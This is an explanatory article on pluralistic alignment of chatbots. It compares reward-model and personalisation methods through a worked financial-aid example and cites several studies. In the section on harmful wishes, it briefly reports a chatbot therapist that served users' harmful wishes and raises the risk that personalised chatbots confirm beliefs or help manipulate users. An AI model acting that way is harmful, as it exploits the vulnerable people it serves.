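Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that standard training and Nash learning are both too sensitive to tiny majorities. If support for a response rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, a chatbot trained by either method without a penalty switches from never giving it to always giving it. They propose making a response's probability roughly proportional to the share of people who like it best.

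Anonymous comparisons put an upper limit on that share. Everyone who ranks blue first also prefers it to each rival, so that share can't be higher than blue's lowest win rate. The lowest win rates are 40% for red, 60% for blue and 0% for green. These limits add up to 100%, as the true shares must, so each share equals its limit. Usually the limits add up to more than 100%, and the data then allow a range of possible shares.

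The method also limits what a group can gain by lying, because the group's influence depends on its size. But it counts only first choices, and the calculation assumes that everyone has a fixed ranking. If people choose inconsistently, as in the financial-aid example, the method would count the information as the first choice of 41.5% of users, even though only 20% are better off with it.

### Several reward models at once

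Another approach keeps a small set of reward models, each with its own ranking of the responses, and gives each one a weight. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses,

total weight of the reward models that prefer *a* = share of raters who prefer *a*

One method trains a set of weighted models to match how raters split. If 70% of raters prefer one answer, models with 70% of the total weight should rank it higher. Training requires several raters per pair of answers, but the developer doesn't need to know who they are or sort them into groups. Finding a set that matches the raters perfectly is computationally hard, so the method adds one model at a time and trains each new model on the disagreement that the earlier ones failed to capture.

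A developer can train a chatbot for each reward model in the finished set, then show users all the answers, merge the answers into one, let users pick the chatbot that suits them, or choose a chatbot at random according to the weights. For the financial-aid question, merging would probably be best, since a single line about the grant barely inconveniences most users.

The researchers tested the method on four datasets, one of which used model scores instead of human ratings. With only two to four reward models, the set matched the raters' splits better than any single model that always predicts the majority's choice could. This is a low bar, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70–30 split for a pair. The minority's preference is lost later, when training pushes the chatbot towards the higher score. The results show that a few reward models can represent disagreement,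 but not that users would prefer the resulting chatbots.

Very small groups can still be left out. A set of models that ignored a 2% group would misstate the split for any pair by at most 2 percentage points. The researchers measure error by the average squared difference, which would be at most 0.0004. They proved that the number of models required grows no faster than 1 divided by the permitted error, so getting the error below 0.0004 could take thousands of models, but they tested sets of only up to eight. They also show that a developer can remove models with extreme views without losing much accuracy. That may exclude views that most people would find dangerous, but it could also remove the only model that represents a harmless minority.

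### Scoring by the worst likely reaction

A cautious developer can train the chatbot on the low end of the score range that Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates for each response. A response then scores well only if it is acceptable in nearly every hidden context. This resembles max-min training but doesn't require the developer to know the groups.

In the researchers' test on jailbreak prompts, predicting a range of scores for each response helped only when they judged the response by the bottom 1% of its range. When they used the average of the range instead, the two versions of the method scored the harmful answer higher on 30.5% and 32.1% of prompts, which was worse than the standard reward model. A reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons did far better than any of these, at 3.7%, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

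A group that makes up less than 1% of raters can fall below the cut-off, so its objections may not count. If the range is a bell curve, the bottom 1% begins 2.3 standard deviations below the average. Careless ratings can widen the curve as much as real objections do.

The cautious choice also depends on the zero point. In the financial-aid example, it is to leave the information out only if scores are measured from the response without it. If they are measured from each group's preferred response, the low end of the scores is −1 for including the information and −10 for leaving it out, so the cautious choice is to include it. The method is easiest to defend where one response is a safe default, such as declining to help with a dangerous request.

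### Personalisation

All the methods so far produce one chatbot, or a small set of them, for everybody. Personalisation gives each user or group its own version. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* reviews several ways to do this. A developer can store a compact description of each user's tastes, add a small set of adjustable parameters for each user to a shared model, send questions to different specialised parts of a model, or put facts about the user before the question. One system can serve thousands of these small sets of parameters from a single graphics processor, which limits the cost. The paper cites gains of 15–30% over models without personalisation on a benchmark of personalised tasks.

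The paper argues that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. The financial-aid example supports this if the chatbot knows who needs the information, because it can then include it for the 20% who benefit and leave it out for everyone else. The table compares this with the other methods, counting a chatbot that never includes the information as zero.

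| Method | How often users see the information | Average benefit per user |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, without a penalty | Never | 0 |
| Standard training, penalty weight 0.1 | 3% of the time | 0.04 |
| Answers in proportion to raters' choices | 42% of the time | 0.50 |
| Max-min training, measured by regret | 91% of the time | 1.09 |
| Averaging the groups' rewards | Always | 1.20 |
| Personalisation, with perfect recognition | Always for the 20% who need it, never for the rest | 2.00 |

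The weakness of personalisation is that the chatbot may not recognise low-income students. If it identifies only half of them, and never mistakes anyone else for one, the average benefit falls to 1.0, which is less than if everyone saw the information. Personalisation does better than showing everyone the information only if the chatbot recognises more than 60% of the students who need help. Some of them have never heard of the grant and won't ask about it, and guessing a teenager's family income from their messages raises privacy concerns. A sensible compromise is to include the information by default and let users turn it off.

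#### Harmful wishes and shared standards

The most serious objection is that a chatbot that learns what each person wants can serve harmful wishes more effectively, as the chatbot therapist in Williams and colleagues' experiment did. Such a chatbot could also confirm people's existing beliefs, and its knowledge of a user would help anyone who wanted to manipulate that user.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* proposes "bounded personalization", in which a model can adapt its style, tone, length and technical level to each user. Personalization on value-laden topics, on sensitive content and in conversations with vulnerable people requires safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Factual accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. These limits also address the concern that billions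 of different chatbots would leave regulators with no common standard to check.

These boundaries are reasonable, but the hardest cases fall between them, because one sentence can express both warmth towards a distressed user, which is a matter of tone, and agreement with a delusion, which is a matter of safety. The paper also replies that pooled training manipulates people too, by making them more alike. It cites research in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. That is a real harm of pooling, but a system that can exploit one person's particular weaknesses poses a different danger.

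### Who defines the groups

Max-min training and averaging by group both depend on how the developer divides the raters. Suppose the developer of the college chatbot groups students by region, and low-income students make up 20% of every region. Each region's reward model will score the response with aid information 0.34 lower, just as the pooled model did. Every group appears to prefer the response without the information, so max-min training leaves it out. Bridging rules have the same weakness when a minority is spread across both camps.

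One reason Halpern and colleagues give for avoiding predefined groups is that demographic traits explain only part of people's preferences, so two people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. But without named groups, it is harder to check whether a particular community has been well served. In "jury learning", an approach Coyne discusses, the developer explicitly chooses which groups of raters determine the answer and in what proportions, and then has to defend those proportions.

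Software can also find the groups. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) sorted 60 raters into three clusters and trained a reward model for each. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of raters' choices correctly, while the separate models predicted 67.9%. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

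The researchers simulated all 60 raters, programming 20 to prefer concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. The study therefore shows what happens when clear groups exist, but not whether real raters form such groups. Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority, but all three were the same size, so group size can't explain the imbalance under the single model. The "majority" went from best served under that model to worst served after the change.

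The test was also small. It used a held-out quarter of the raters, which would give about 240 comparisons, or roughly 80 per group. The margin of error for each group is then around 11 points, so the narrowing of the gap could be chance, though the rise in overall accuracy is convincing. The researchers trained only reward models, not a chatbot.

### Use in deployed chatbots

Pairwise calibration needs data on how raters split, but Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems use majority verdicts, which discard those splits. The experiments with max-min training, SharedRep-RLHF, pairwise calibration and risk-averse scoring used research models, and they don't show whether any company uses these methods in a product. Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning, but its commercial chatbots may not use it. Companies publish few details of their training, so some may use such methods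 without saying so.

Some chatbots already personalise their answers in a simple way, by remembering earlier conversations or following a user's standing instructions. They add this information to the prompt, but the underlying model is usually one that the company trained on pooled preferences. A user can ask for shorter answers or a different tone, but a student who doesn't know that a grant exists still depends on the shared model to mention it unprompted.
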